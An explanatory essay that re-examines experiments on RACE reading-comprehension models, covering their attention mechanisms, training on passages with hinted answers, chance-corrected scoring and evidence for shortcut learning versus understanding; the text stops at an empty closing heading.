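# Whether neural reading-comprehension models learn to understand language or only patterns in their training data

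## The reading test, the models and the question

Reading comprehension is the ability to understand a written text. Schools test it by giving students a passage and asking questions about it, and artificial intelligence researchers test computers the same way. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) described building a computer that could pass such a test as a central goal that their field had not yet reached. A reading-comprehension model is a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers) that receives a passage and a question and returns an answer. Depending on the test, it fills in a missing word, marks part of the passage, or picks one of several options.

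Whether neural reading-comprehension models understand what they process is an old dispute. *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2019) trained five models on exam passages that stated the answer outright. The models then scored 95 to 99% on new passages of the same kind, but 27 to 29% on the ordinary exam, where guessing scores 25%. The paper concluded that the models learn patterns in their training data and understand nothing. How well the results support that conclusion depends on what the exam asks, how the models arrive at an answer, and what training does to them.

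### The exam

An item of the kind these models face, invented for illustration, might run like this:

> Mei wanted to take the early bus to her grandmother's village. It had rained all night, though, and the river road was under water. The driver told his passengers that he would leave at noon instead.
>
> Why did Mei set off later than she had planned?
>
> A. She missed the early bus.
> B. Her grandmother was ill.
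> C. Flooding had closed the route.
> D. The driver had lost his way.

The answer is C, which shares no content words with the passage. A person reaches this answer by connecting "under water" with flooding, and the flooding with the new departure time. Option A is wrong, although it repeats "early bus" from the passage.

The real items came from RACE, a collection that Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) assembled from three Chinese websites carrying English exams for middle and high school students aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions. The raw data contained 519,878 questions. Lai and colleagues removed duplicate articles, anything that relied on a picture or table, and every question without exactly four options, which left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages. The average passage is 322 words long.

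RACE was hard by the standards of its time. In most earlier large collections, the answer was a word or phrase copied from the passage, so a program could answer many questions by searching for matching words. RACE's answer options can use any words. Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers sort 500 of the questions by what it took to answer them. Word matching was enough for 15.8%, compared with 39.8% in SQuAD, a popular set of questions on Wikipedia articles. About 59% required reasoning from one or more sentences, compared with about 20% in SQuAD.

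A simple program scored 32.2% by picking the option whose words, together with the question's, best matched some stretch of the passage. The two neural networks that Lai and colleagues tried scored 43.3% and 44.1%. Two years later, Parikh and colleagues put the best models at 45% and people at about 90%.

Both of those round figures need qualifying. *ElimiNet* (2019), by the same four authors, reported 47.2% for a combination of two models. The human figure is even less certain. Lai and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 73.3%, but the researchers doubted that all of them had read properly. The researchers also gave a "ceiling" of 94.5%, which is the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score that anyone achieved. Ninety percent is a reasonable guess at what a careful adult would get. The gap between people and models was wide on any of these figures.

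### From words to an answer

Researchers built two of the five models mainly to fill in blanked-out words and the other three to mark a stretch of text, so all five had to be adapted for multiple choice. Lai and colleagues adapted the first two to RACE, and Parikh and colleagues gave the other three the same kind of final stage. The five models therefore share a common scheme, which is easiest to see in the simplest of them, Chen and colleagues' Stanford Attention Reader.

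The network first replaces each word with a vector, a list of (in this case) 100 numbers. A recurrent network then goes through the words in order and updates a running vector $h$ at each one. In the type that Chen and colleagues used, the update is a mixture of old and new:

$$h_i = (1 - z_i) \odot h_{i-1} + z_i \odot \tilde{h}_i$$

Here $\tilde{h}_i$ is a candidate for the new state, computed from the current word and the previous state, $z_i$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to overwrite, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. A second network does the same from the last word to the first, and the model joins the two results. The vector for "road" in Mei's story therefore depends on both "river" before it and "under water" after it. This stage produces one vector $p_i$ for each passage word, one vector $q$ for the whole question,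 and one vector $o_k$ for each option.

Next comes attention, the step that is supposed to find the relevant part of the passage. The model computes a match score between each passage word and the question, and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(p_i^\top W_1 q)}{\sum_j \exp(p_j^\top W_1 q)}$$

The matrix $W_1$ is a table of learned numbers that determines what counts as a match. The exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes them add up to 1, an operation that goes by the name of softmax. If a passage had four words with match scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first word would get a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. The model then adds up the passage vectors in these proportions:

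$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$$

The sum $s$ stands for the passage as seen from the question. The last step compares it with each of the four options, through a second learned table $W_2$, and the option with the highest probability wins:

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(o_k^\top W_2 s)}{\sum_{m=1}^{4} \exp(o_m^\top W_2 s)}$$

If the model works as intended on Mei's item, it puts most of the weight on "the river road was under water", and $s$ matches the vector for "Flooding had closed the route" better than it matches the other three.

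The model reduces the whole passage to a single vector before processing any option, so it cannot go back to the text to check a particular option, as a student does when crossing out wrong answers. *ElimiNet* was an attempt to imitate this process of elimination. The model also has no step that represents a fact, such as the road being closed, in a form that one could inspect, so any understanding it has of the passage must lie in the learned numbers.

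The other four models make the middle of the scheme more elaborate. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents the Gated Attention Reader, which goes over the passage several times. On each pass, it builds a separate summary of the question for every passage word, giving most weight to the question words that match that passage word. It then multiplies the passage word's vector and the summary entry by entry. This filters the vector, because an entry near zero in the summary shrinks the corresponding entry in the vector to almost nothing.

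*Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2016) describes the Dynamic Co-attention Network, which computes a match score for every pair of a passage word and a question word. It uses the resulting table to weight passage words by the question and question words by the passage. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) describes BiDAF, which uses a similar table but learns the matching function and runs the result through two more recurrent layers. The Mnemonic Reader, described in *Mnemonic Reader for Machine Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and Qiu, 2017), adds a table that matches the passage against itself. This is meant to help the model connect distant sentences, since recurrent networks tend to lose information over long stretches of text.

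In Parikh and colleagues' runs on RACE, the three more elaborate models all scored just under 42%, below the Stanford Attention Reader (43.3%) and the Gated Attention Reader (44.1%). Some of that gap may come from how Parikh and colleagues adapted the models. For instance, they simplified BiDAF by removing the part that builds word vectors from letters, and Seo and colleagues, who designed BiDAF, had found that it does a little worse on SQuAD without that part.

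### What the models contain before training

Almost everything in these networks starts out as random numbers. The exception is the word vectors. All five original papers took them from GloVe, a ready-made table that researchers at Stanford had computed from very large amounts of text. Its principle, as *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) sets it out, is that the product of two word vectors should approximate the logarithm of how often the two words occur together:

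$$t_i^\top t_j \approx \log M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors, so "doctor" lies close to "nurse". "Red" also lies close to "green", which is a nuisance when the question is what color something was.

GloVe vectors contain real knowledge about words, and it helps. Dhingra and colleagues, whose GloVe vectors came from about 6 billion words of text, called them an important source of prior knowledge. When they replaced them with vectors computed only from the texts of one fill-in-the-blank test, accuracy on that test fell from 68.0% to 62.5%, a bigger drop than removing any other component caused. Xiong and colleagues used GloVe vectors built from a far larger crawl of the web. For RACE, Lai and colleagues began with GloVe vectors of 100 numbers each. Parikh and colleagues do not name the vectors behind their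 2019 results, but they probably used GloVe, given the papers they were following.

A table of word vectors has one entry per word and no information about sentences. It does not show how "not" changes a claim, who "he" refers to, or why "instead" in Mei's story means that the early bus did not leave early. The models had to learn this from the exam questions in their training data, with their other weights starting at random values.

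### Training, testing and chance

Training adjusts the numbers so that the right options become more probable. The measure of failure is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(\text{correct option of question } n)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers and $N$ for the number of questions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of 1.39. If it gives the correct option 90%, the loss on that question is 0.11. Gradient descent works out, for each number in $\theta$, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and then moves all of them a small step that way:

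$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Lai and colleagues used a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 for the Stanford Attention Reader and 0.3 for the Gated Attention Reader. Training repeats the update over small batches of questions, going through the data many times.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct option, not on how it arrived at that probability. If some feature of the options or the wording happens to correlate with correct answers, using that feature lowers the loss just as well as reading the passage would. Using such a feature is called a shortcut.

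A network with millions of adjustable numbers (the original BiDAF has about 2.6 million) might also simply memorize its training questions, so researchers keep some questions out of training. Lai and colleagues trained on 87,866 questions, used 4,887 to choose settings such as the step size, and kept 4,934 only for testing. A good test score therefore rules out pure memorization but not shortcuts, because the test questions come from the same websites and the same sort of exam writer as the training questions. If teachers tended to make the correct option a little longer than the others, for example, both sets would contain that pattern.

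With four options per question, random guessing gets 25% of questions right on average. This chance accuracy is the baseline for every RACE score. A model at 44% is 19 points above it, out of a possible 75. On 4,934 questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is only about 0.6 percentage points, so the score would fall between 23.8% and 26.2% about 95% of the time.

### The two hypotheses

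Understanding can be defined more or less strictly, but a working definition is enough to make the dispute testable. If a model understands language, it gets its answers from what the passage says and continues to do so when the wording or setting changes. A model that has learned only patterns relies instead on regularities peculiar to its training data.

The two hypotheses differ mainly in whether the patterns a model learns are peculiar to its training data. A person who connects "under water" with "flooding" is also relying on a regularity learned from experience of English. That regularity is part of understanding because it holds in exams, newspapers and conversation alike, whereas a habit of one group of exam writers holds only in their exams. The hypotheses are therefore two ends of a scale, and a model could well fall between them, with sound knowledge of some things and patterns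 specific to the exams for the rest.

A model could score 44% on the ordinary test set through either comprehension or local regularities. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the test so that the two lead to different results. Most earlier attempts had made the questions harder or more confusing, but Parikh and colleagues made them easier. They reasoned that a student will do far better on an exam once someone adds hints that point to the answers, and that a model that had learned to understand language should improve in the same way.

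In the first results on RACE, the crowdworkers and the simple word-matching program both did best on the questions that needed only word matching. The Stanford Attention Reader did no better on those questions than on the ones that called for reasoning. Lai and colleagues were surprised by this and suggested that it might be because reasoning questions make up more of the data, or because the options in word-matching questions are often words like "green", "red", "blue" and "yellow", whose vectors the network can hardly tell apart.

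## How models trained on real exams do when the answer is written into the passage

Parikh and colleagues first trained the five models on ordinary RACE questions and tested them on copies of the test set that they had altered to make the answer easier to find. They assumed that people who have learned to answer hard questions do even better on easy ones.

The premise is plausible, but the researchers assumed it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later tested it on language models in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. They wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one requires every step of the easy one plus at least one more. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms two houses have, and the hard one how many windows those bedrooms have. GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model, solved the easy question 92.2% of the time when it had solved the hard one.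 Yang and colleagues also assumed that people would score 100% apart from careless mistakes.

Most of the easy RACE versions are not easier in this strict sense. Adding a sentence to a passage without removing anything should not lower the score, because anyone who could answer the question before can still answer it. But for the score to rise, the reader has to notice that the last sentence restates the question and take the answer from it. The models were trained only on exam passages, which do not contain the kinds of hints and answer keys that students have long been used to.

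### One question in its easy versions

One RACE passage is about how postage stamps began. In an English village, a girl named Alice hands back a letter because she cannot pay the postage, which the receiver had to pay at that time. Sir Rowland Hill pays for her, then learns that her fiancé, Tom, had already given her his news through signs on the envelope. Hill works out a plan in which the sender pays by buying a stamp. One question is "The idea of using stamps was thought of by _", and the options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom.

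The table shows what becomes of this question in the main easy versions, with the lowest and highest score among the five models.

| Version | What changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 41.8–44.1% |
| P3 | The passage gains a last sentence: "The idea of using stamps was thought of by Sir Rowland Hill." | 42.1–44.9% |
| P9 (hint version) | The passage opens with "The answer to [question] is at the end of the passage" and closes with "The answer to [question] is Sir Rowland Hill" | 42.0–45.1% |
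| P7 | The P3 sentence replaces the whole passage | 46.1–55.6% |
| P8 | "Sir Rowland Hill" replaces the whole passage | 49.5–66.0% |
| Q1 | The question ends with "Answer is Sir Rowland Hill" | 40.6–42.6% |
| Q2 | The question ends with "Answer is not the government, Alice Brown, Tom" | 27.8–37.2% |
| O2 | The options are Sir Rowland Hill, "nine", "suspicious" and "How to avoid holiday feasting" | 37.9–43.6% |
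| O3, three options | One wrong option disappears | 50.1–52.0% |
| O3, two options | Two wrong options disappear | 65.0–66.2% |

The three strange options in the O2 row come from other RACE questions, about a park's opening hours, a writer's attitude and the best title for a passage.

There are six more versions. P1 adds only the answer to the end of the passage. P2 adds the question followed by the answer, and P6 replaces the passage with that pair. In P4, a text-simplification program rewrites the passage, and in P5, human annotators cut it to the sentences needed to answer the question. O1 combines each option with the question into a full sentence. To make these sentences, the researchers filled in the blank where a question had one, as most RACE questions do, and used grammatical rules for the rest.

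All scores here follow the paper's results tables. Its text mislabels some versions, for example by presenting the results for P6 and P7 as those for P5 and P6.

### Adding to the passage and replacing it

Adding text to a full passage barely raised scores. The five models averaged 42.6% on the original test set and between 43.2% and 43.3% on each of P1, P2, P3 and P9. Every model gained a little on all four versions, so the added words probably had some effect. But the meaning of the hint did not cause the gain, because P1, which adds the answer with no sentence around it, helped as much as P9, which gives directions to the answer and then states it.

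Replacing the passage raised the average more, to 48.7% on P7 and 54.3% on P8, probably because the models compare the options only with a weighted sum of the passage's word vectors. RACE passages average 322 words, questions 10 and options 5. If a model spread its weight evenly, the answer's words would make up about 1.6% of the sum on P3, 35% on P7 and all of it on P8, which is the same order in which the scores rise.

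The P8 scores are still strangely low. The Stanford Attention Reader reached 66.0%, and the other four models scored between 49.5% and 53.9%. The passage in P8 is identical to the right option, so a program that looked for each option's text in the passage would get nearly everything right. Parikh and colleagues expected even a model that ignores word order to do well. The five models process passages and options with separate networks, so the same words can produce different vectors in each. Training on the ordinary exam did little to reward matching the two. Wrong options on that exam also borrow words from the passage, which is why the simple word-matching program gets only 32.2% on it.

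Matching identical words is about the crudest pattern there is, and it would have been enough for P8. The low scores are evidence against comprehension, but they also rule out this most obvious shortcut, which complicates the claim that the models only match patterns.

P5 is probably the fairest of the passage versions, since it consists of ordinary prose with nothing pasted in. One of its questions asks what the writer paid for a first meal at an Italian restaurant. The annotators cut that passage from 272 words to 56, but the reader still has to add the price of a sandwich to the price of a salad. They shortened the passages by hand, so P5 covers only 500 questions. On those questions the models scored 39.0 to 41.6% with the full passages and 39.7 to 43.1% with the shortened ones. The biggest gain was 3.9 points, for the Mnemonic Reader, and the standard deviation of a single score on 500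 questions is about 2.2 points. Finding the right sentences was apparently not the main difficulty, since the models still answered most questions wrong when given only those sentences.

P4 is hard to interpret. Three models lost between 7 and 10 points on the simplified passages, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. The paper does not report checking whether a person could still answer the questions after the program rewrote the text, and automatic simplification can easily drop the detail that a question depends on.

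The Stanford Attention Reader, the simplest of the five models, scored highest in 10 of the 14 rows for easy versions in the main results table. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the more complex models had adapted too closely (overfitted) to the original RACE data. But in six of those ten rows the lead was under 0.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. The lead was large only on P6, P7 and P8, where almost no passage is left.

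### Where the attention goes

The researchers also used the easy versions to check the attention step, because they knew exactly where the answer was in each passage. For P2 and P6, they first measured how often the answer's words together received less weight than they would if the weight were spread evenly over the passage. For a five-word answer in a 337-word passage, an even share is 1.5%. On P2, the answer received less than its even share in 27 to 32% of questions for four of the models, and in 65% for the Dynamic Co-attention Network.

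The researchers present these figures as a failure, but the figures also mean that four of the five models gave the answer more than its even share about 70% of the time. The count is close to meaningless on P6, where the passage consists of only the question and the answer. Whenever one gets less than its share, the other must get more, so the two percentages add up to exactly 100 for every model. The answer got less than its share in 43 to 56% of cases, which is close to chance.

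A second measurement is more informative. The researchers took every run of words as long as the answer, ranked the runs by total weight, and averaged one divided by the rank of the answer's own run. A model that always put the answer first would get 1. On P2 the Dynamic Co-attention Network got 0.09 and the other four between 0.005 and 0.012. For comparison, if the order of the $n$ runs were random, the expected value would be

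$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r}$$

which is about 0.019 for the 333 or so runs in an average passage. Four models fell below even that, because a random order sometimes puts the answer near the top and theirs almost never did. Their weights seem to have been thinly spread, with an unremarkable share for the answer.

All the models except the Stanford Attention Reader also compute a table of match scores between passage words and question words. P2 contains an exact copy of the question, which should stand out in this table. Ranked the same way as before, the copy scored between 0.024 and 0.080, and the two lowest scores are barely better than a random order would give. In three of the four models, the answer's words ranked higher than the copy of the question.

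The Mnemonic Reader's extra table, which matches the passage against itself, did better. In P9, the first and last sentences share the whole text of the question. When the researchers ranked stretches of the passage by how strongly they matched the first sentence, the last sentence scored 0.496, about what it would score if it always ranked second. The table therefore connected the two halves of the hint, but nothing later in the network turned that connection into an answer, and the model scored only 42.1% on P9.

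Attention weights are indirect evidence, however. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention step, much like the Stanford Attention Reader's. On fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN news stories, they compared each word's weight with a measure of how strongly the word affected the output. The rank correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would mean full agreement. On many of their tests, shuffling the weights at random also left the output nearly the same. One likely reason is that a recurrent network's vector for each word also carries information from the words around it.

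*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) argued that a model's attention weights can still be informative even if other weights would produce the same output, and proposed further tests of their validity. Kadem and Zheng review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They conclude that weights can suggest what a model relies on, but that establishing it takes an intervention, such as disabling part of the model and seeing whether the output changes.

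The easy versions are a crude intervention of this kind, but they change the input instead of the network. When the researchers removed everything but the answer, the Stanford Attention Reader's score rose from 44.9% on P3 to 66.0% on P8. This is consistent with the answer being lost in a long weighted sum, and it does not depend on trusting the weights.

### Telling the model in the question

In Q1, the question ends with the answer. Four of the five models did slightly worse than on the original, and the fifth gained 0.7 points. The Stanford Attention Reader had almost no way to benefit from the hint. As Lai and colleagues set it up for RACE, the model uses the question only to decide how much weight each passage word gets, and never compares the question with the options. At best, "Answer is Sir Rowland Hill" could increase the weight on Hill's name in the passage, which is impossible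 when the right option's words do not occur there. Its Q1 score therefore reflects its design more than what it learned. The other four models blend the question into their passage vectors, so they had some way of using the hint, but their scores give no sign that they did.

In Q2, which names the three wrong options as wrong, the average fell to 34.0%, and the Mnemonic Reader dropped to 27.8%, not far above chance. Part of the fall may be due to the length of the Q2 questions, which are much longer than anything in the training data. A more specific explanation involves attention. If attention favors passage words that resemble the question, then listing three wrong options in the question pulls the weighted sum toward those options. The word "not" should reverse this effect, but evidently it did not. Of all the easy versions, Q2 comes closest to showing that the models misread the text,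 since the added words changed their answers in the wrong direction.

### The one version that people took

Parikh and colleagues expected people to get nearly 100% on most of these versions. They tested people on only one, O2, in which the wrong options come from unrelated questions. People who saw the question and the four options but not the passage got 86.4% of 500 such questions right.

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) had crowdworkers guess the answers to unaltered RACE questions without the passage. The crowdworkers got about 39% right, 47 points below the human score on O2. The two groups of people and the two samples of questions differ, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that O2 is far easier for people. All five models, which were given the passage, did slightly worse on O2 than on the original.

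People can solve O2 by elimination. "Thought of by" needs to be followed by a person or an organization, and "nine" is neither. The Stanford Attention Reader cannot directly make that comparison because it does not match options with the question. It does match them with the passage, and a title about holiday feasting is a poor fit for a story about postage. If the models had been choosing options mainly by how well they fit the passage, O2 should have raised their scores considerably. Much of their accuracy on the ordinary exam therefore probably came from something else.

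The human scores for the other versions are still assumptions. They are safe enough for P8 or Q1, where the task is to repeat what is on the page. They are less safe for P4, and the researchers do not claim that the O1 change makes the task much easier. The models scored 39.0 to 39.9% on O1, a little below their original results.

### Middle-school questions

RACE contains middle-school and high-school exam questions, and the middle-school ones are meant to be easier. Parikh and colleagues trained the models on high-school questions alone and tested them on both kinds. Every model did worse on the middle-school questions, with scores of 36.6 to 39.9%, compared with 40.2 to 41.6% on the high-school ones. With 1,436 questions in the middle-school set, only the Gated Attention Reader's drop of 5.0 points clearly exceeds the sampling error. The other models dropped 1.1 to 1.9 points. When Lai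 and colleagues trained two of the models on both levels together, each model's scores on the two levels differed by about a point or less, and one model did better on middle school while the other did better on high school.

People do find the middle-school questions easier. Lai and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 85.1% on them and 69.4% on the high-school questions. Berzak and colleagues got similar results from their own crowdworkers, while university students working in a laboratory scored 90.7% and 82.2%. But they also found more flawed questions in the high-school exam, where three judges agreed that 22.5% had no single right answer, compared with 8.0% for middle school. On that basis, they estimated the highest meaningful score at 94.7% for middle school and 86.4% for high school. That 8.3-point difference is nearly as large as the 8.5-point gap in the university students' scores.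 For careful adult readers, then, the middle-school exam may be easier mainly because its questions are better written.

Faulty questions should lower the models' scores too, so it is still odd that the models show no such gap. But a gap would not have been a sign of understanding either, because the simple word-matching program, which understands nothing, scored 37.3% on middle-school questions and 30.4% on high-school ones.

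### Fewer options

In O3, Parikh and colleagues removed wrong options at random. The best score rose from 44.1% with four options to 52.0% with three and 66.2% with two. Since guessing also gets easier with fewer options, they measured improvement relative to chance, $(a - c)/c$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance accuracy. This improvement fell from 76% to 57% to 32%, and they concluded that removing confusing options does not make the task much easier for the models.

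The measure cannot support this conclusion, because its maximum falls too. A perfect reader is 300% better than chance with four options, 200% with three and 100% with two. A fairer measure divides by the room that chance leaves:

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

| Options | Best accuracy | Improvement relative to chance | Maximum possible | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.1% | 76% | 300% | 25% |
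| 3 | 52.0% | 57% | 200% | 28% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 32% | 100% | 32% |

On the corrected measure the best model improves as options disappear.

Results from human exams confirm that the original measure misleads. Chen, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, compared physicians' scores on two specialist exams before and after examiners dropped the least-chosen wrong option from every question. The average went from 65.7% to 67.7% on one exam and from 71.8% to 71.7% on the other. Relative to chance, the first average fell from 163% above to 103% above, but that is no reason to think the physicians could not understand the questions. Zoanetti, Beaves and colleagues (2013), in *Fixed or mixed*, found a gain of 5.7 points in a similar comparison on a test about monitoring babies during labor. The models gained about 8 to 9 points when the options went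 from four to three. This is only a rough comparison, because the examiners removed the least-chosen wrong option and Parikh and colleagues removed one at random, but it gives no reason to call the models' gain small.

O3 could not have revealed much about these models. They score each option separately against the passage, so removing one option doesn't change the order of the others. The two-option result adds nothing to the scores from the original exam, where the right option outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time.

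In a better version of this test, annotators marked the most confusing wrong option in 500 questions, and the researchers removed that option instead of a random one. Four of the five models did slightly worse than after random removal, and the fifth gained 2.2 points. Differences of this size on 500 questions could easily be due to chance. Still, if the models had been choosing the same wrong options that tempt people, their scores should have gone up.

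## Training on passages that state the answer, then testing on the real exam

In all of these tests the models had trained only on ordinary exam passages, so they may have missed the hints because nothing in training had rewarded using them. Parikh and colleagues therefore also trained models on passages that contain the hints, then tested them on the ordinary exam.

### The experiment

They published such results for only one easy version, P9, the hint version. They altered the training passages in the same way as the test passages. The opening and closing hints both repeat the question, so a passage with five questions becomes five passages, each with its own hint. The questions, the options and the rest of the passage stay as the examiners wrote them. The hint adds about 39 words to an average passage, and the answer makes up only about 1.4% of the altered passage.

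They then trained a separate copy of each of the five models on the altered passages and tested it on both the hint version of the test set and the original. For comparison, the last column of the table repeats what models of the same design scored on the original test set after ordinary training.

| Model | Hint version, after hint training | Original test set, after hint training | Original test set, after ordinary training |
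|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Attention Reader | 98.66% | 29.07% | 44.08% |
| Stanford Attention Reader | 98.89% | 27.04% | 43.30% |
| Dynamic Co-attention Network | 98.01% | 27.64% | 41.75% |
| BiDAF | 98.46% | 28.25% | 41.75% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 95.07% | 29.45% | 41.97% |
| Average | 97.8% | 28.3% | 42.6% |

The Stanford Attention Reader correctly answered about 99% of the 4,934 questions with hints, and the Mnemonic Reader, the weakest of the five, answered about 95%. After ordinary training, the same designs had scored 42 to 45% on these passages. All five designs can evidently use this kind of hint, and the earlier models failed to use it because of their training data.

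On the original test set, the hint-trained models scored between 27 and 29%. Parikh and colleagues called this close to random guessing. They concluded that such models are "only capable of learning patterns in the training data" and have no understanding of language at all. To judge that conclusion, we first need to know how close the scores are to guessing and how much accuracy the models lost.

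### How close to guessing

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score when every answer is either right or wrong. For someone guessing on the 4,934 questions of the original test set, it comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{4934}} \approx 0.0062$$

or 0.62 percentage points. The lowest of the five scores, 27.04%, is 2.04 points above chance, which is 3.3 standard errors. A guesser would do that well about once in 2,000 attempts. The other four scores are between 4.3 and 7.2 standard errors above chance.

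The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but RACE asks several about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may miss more than one. When Miller accounted for this on the high-school part of RACE, using models from Anthropic, the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points, a factor of 1.10. The same factor would raise 0.62 to 0.68 and leave the lowest score 3.0 standard errors above chance. This adjustment is cautious, because random guesses are independent even when questions share a passage.

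The models did better than guessing, but only slightly. The Stanford Attention Reader answered about 100 more questions correctly than a guesser would, and the Mnemonic Reader about 220 more. A person who knew the answers to 4% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same as the five-model average.

All five models scored above chance, but they trained on the same passages and took the same test. This makes the result less impressive, because any quirk of the exam that helped one model could have helped the others too.

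### Where the extra points could come from

Parikh and colleagues do not discuss these few points. The models could not have gained them by directly learning which letter is most often correct, because they apply the same formula to every option without using its letter. A program that did use the letters could score 28% by always picking C if C were the answer to 28% of the questions.

The order of the options could still matter indirectly. *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023) marks the part of the passage that each option draws on in 1,181 of the high-school test questions. The text behind option A tended to come in the first 30% of the passage, and the text behind option D most often came at the end. A model that has learned to give extra weight to the end of the passage might lean toward D, which would raise its score if D were correct more than a quarter of the time. Zyrianova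 and colleagues do not report how often each letter is correct, and Parikh and colleagues do not report which letters their models chose.

The wording of the options is a more promising explanation. Berzak and colleagues took RoBERTa, a much larger network already pretrained on large amounts of general text, and trained it on the RACE options alone. It picked the right option 40.0% of the time without the passage or the question, so correct options must differ systematically from wrong ones. The hint-trained models were trained on the same kinds of options, though such clues would have helped them little once they could use the hint.

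Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, ran a similar test with ELECTRA, another pretrained network, but removed only the passage and kept the question. They trained it on other reading tests and then tested it on RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE. It scored 31.27% after training on a test of logical reasoning and 38.73% after training on a test of common sense. Using clues learned from quite different tests, ELECTRA beat chance by 6 to 14 points, while the hint-trained models beat it by 2 to 4.5 points. But ELECTRA could also draw on general knowledge from its pretraining, which the hint-trained models lacked.

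Word matching could also account for the extra points, and seems to me the likeliest source.

Hint training rewards choosing the option whose words appear in the passage. Lai and colleagues' simple word-matching program scores about 7 points above chance on the real exam, so even a weak tendency to match words would be enough to produce the 3.3 points that the hint-trained models average.

Parikh and colleagues give only a combined score for each hint-trained model. Separate scores for the middle-school and high-school questions would help to decide whether these models rely on the wording of the options or on word matching. The word-matching program does better on the middle-school questions than on the high-school ones, whereas RoBERTa with only the options does slightly worse (37.8% on middle-school questions and 40.9% on high-school ones).

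The extra points could also include a little real comprehension. Testing the hint-trained models without any passage would have been a simple check, because any points above 25% could not have come from reading it.

### How much the models lost

Most of the drop from 97.8% on the hint version to 28.3% on the original reflects the difference between an easy test and a hard one. Comparing these models with the same designs after ordinary training shows how much hint training lowered their scores. With ordinary training, the designs averaged 42.6% on the original, so even a fall to chance (25%) would have lowered that average by only 17.6 points.

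The share of above-chance accuracy kept is

$$\frac{\text{score after the change} - \text{chance}}{\text{score before it} - \text{chance}} = \frac{28.3 - 25}{42.6 - 25} \approx 0.19$$

The hint-trained models kept about 19% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing and lost the other 14.3 points. These figures exclude chance because guessing alone would earn 59% of the ordinary models' score. Without that subtraction, the hint-trained models would appear to have kept two thirds of the ability (28.3 / 42.6).

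The share ranges from 11% for the Stanford Attention Reader to 26% for the Mnemonic Reader, with a standard error of about 4 points on each. The Stanford Attention Reader did best on the hint version and worst on the real exam, while the Mnemonic Reader did the reverse. Five models are too few to establish that a model keeps more general ability if it learns the hint less thoroughly, and the other three run against that trend by ranking in the same order on both tests.

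All five hint-trained networks also scored below the word-matching program, which looks for overlapping words and got 32.2%. They did so despite training on 87,866 exam questions with the correct answers marked, if they used the full RACE training set.

### Added to the training data or put in its place

Parikh and colleagues describe the experiment inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that easy examples were "added to the training data", but in the results section they describe separate models trained on altered versions of the data, and the table of scores lists the models as trained on P9. The results section is more specific and is probably the accurate account.

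If the models had trained on the hinted passages in addition to all the ordinary ones, a fall to 28% would mean that the hints had somehow made them lose what the ordinary questions teach, which would be remarkable. If the hinted passages replaced the ordinary ones, the models never trained on a question that they had to answer without a hint, so a low score on such questions is much less surprising.

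Other experiments suggest that adding altered passages does far less damage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, trained BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD passages together with copies that contained a misleading extra sentence. It scored 75.1 F1 on the ordinary test, compared with 75.8 for a BiDAF model trained only on the ordinary passages. F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. The added sentences were meant to mislead rather than help, so this is only a partial parallel to P9.

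A closer parallel is *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* by Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that built RACE. They made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD questions. The harder version required the model to recognize a paraphrase. For the easier one, they deleted sentences from the passage so that a shortcut also worked, such as picking the only person named when the question began with "who". They varied the proportion of easier questions in the training data from 0 to 90%, training each model five times at each proportion.

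BiDAF's F1 score on the harder questions fell from 69 to 55 as the share of shortcut questions in its training data rose from 0 to 90%. The model kept most of its score even with only about 630 harder questions left in training. The study did not try 100%, which would have been the counterpart of the P9 experiment. A stated answer is also a more reliable shortcut than those in the study, so a mixture of hinted and ordinary RACE passages might do more harm, but Parikh and colleagues did not report training on one.

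### Other missing controls

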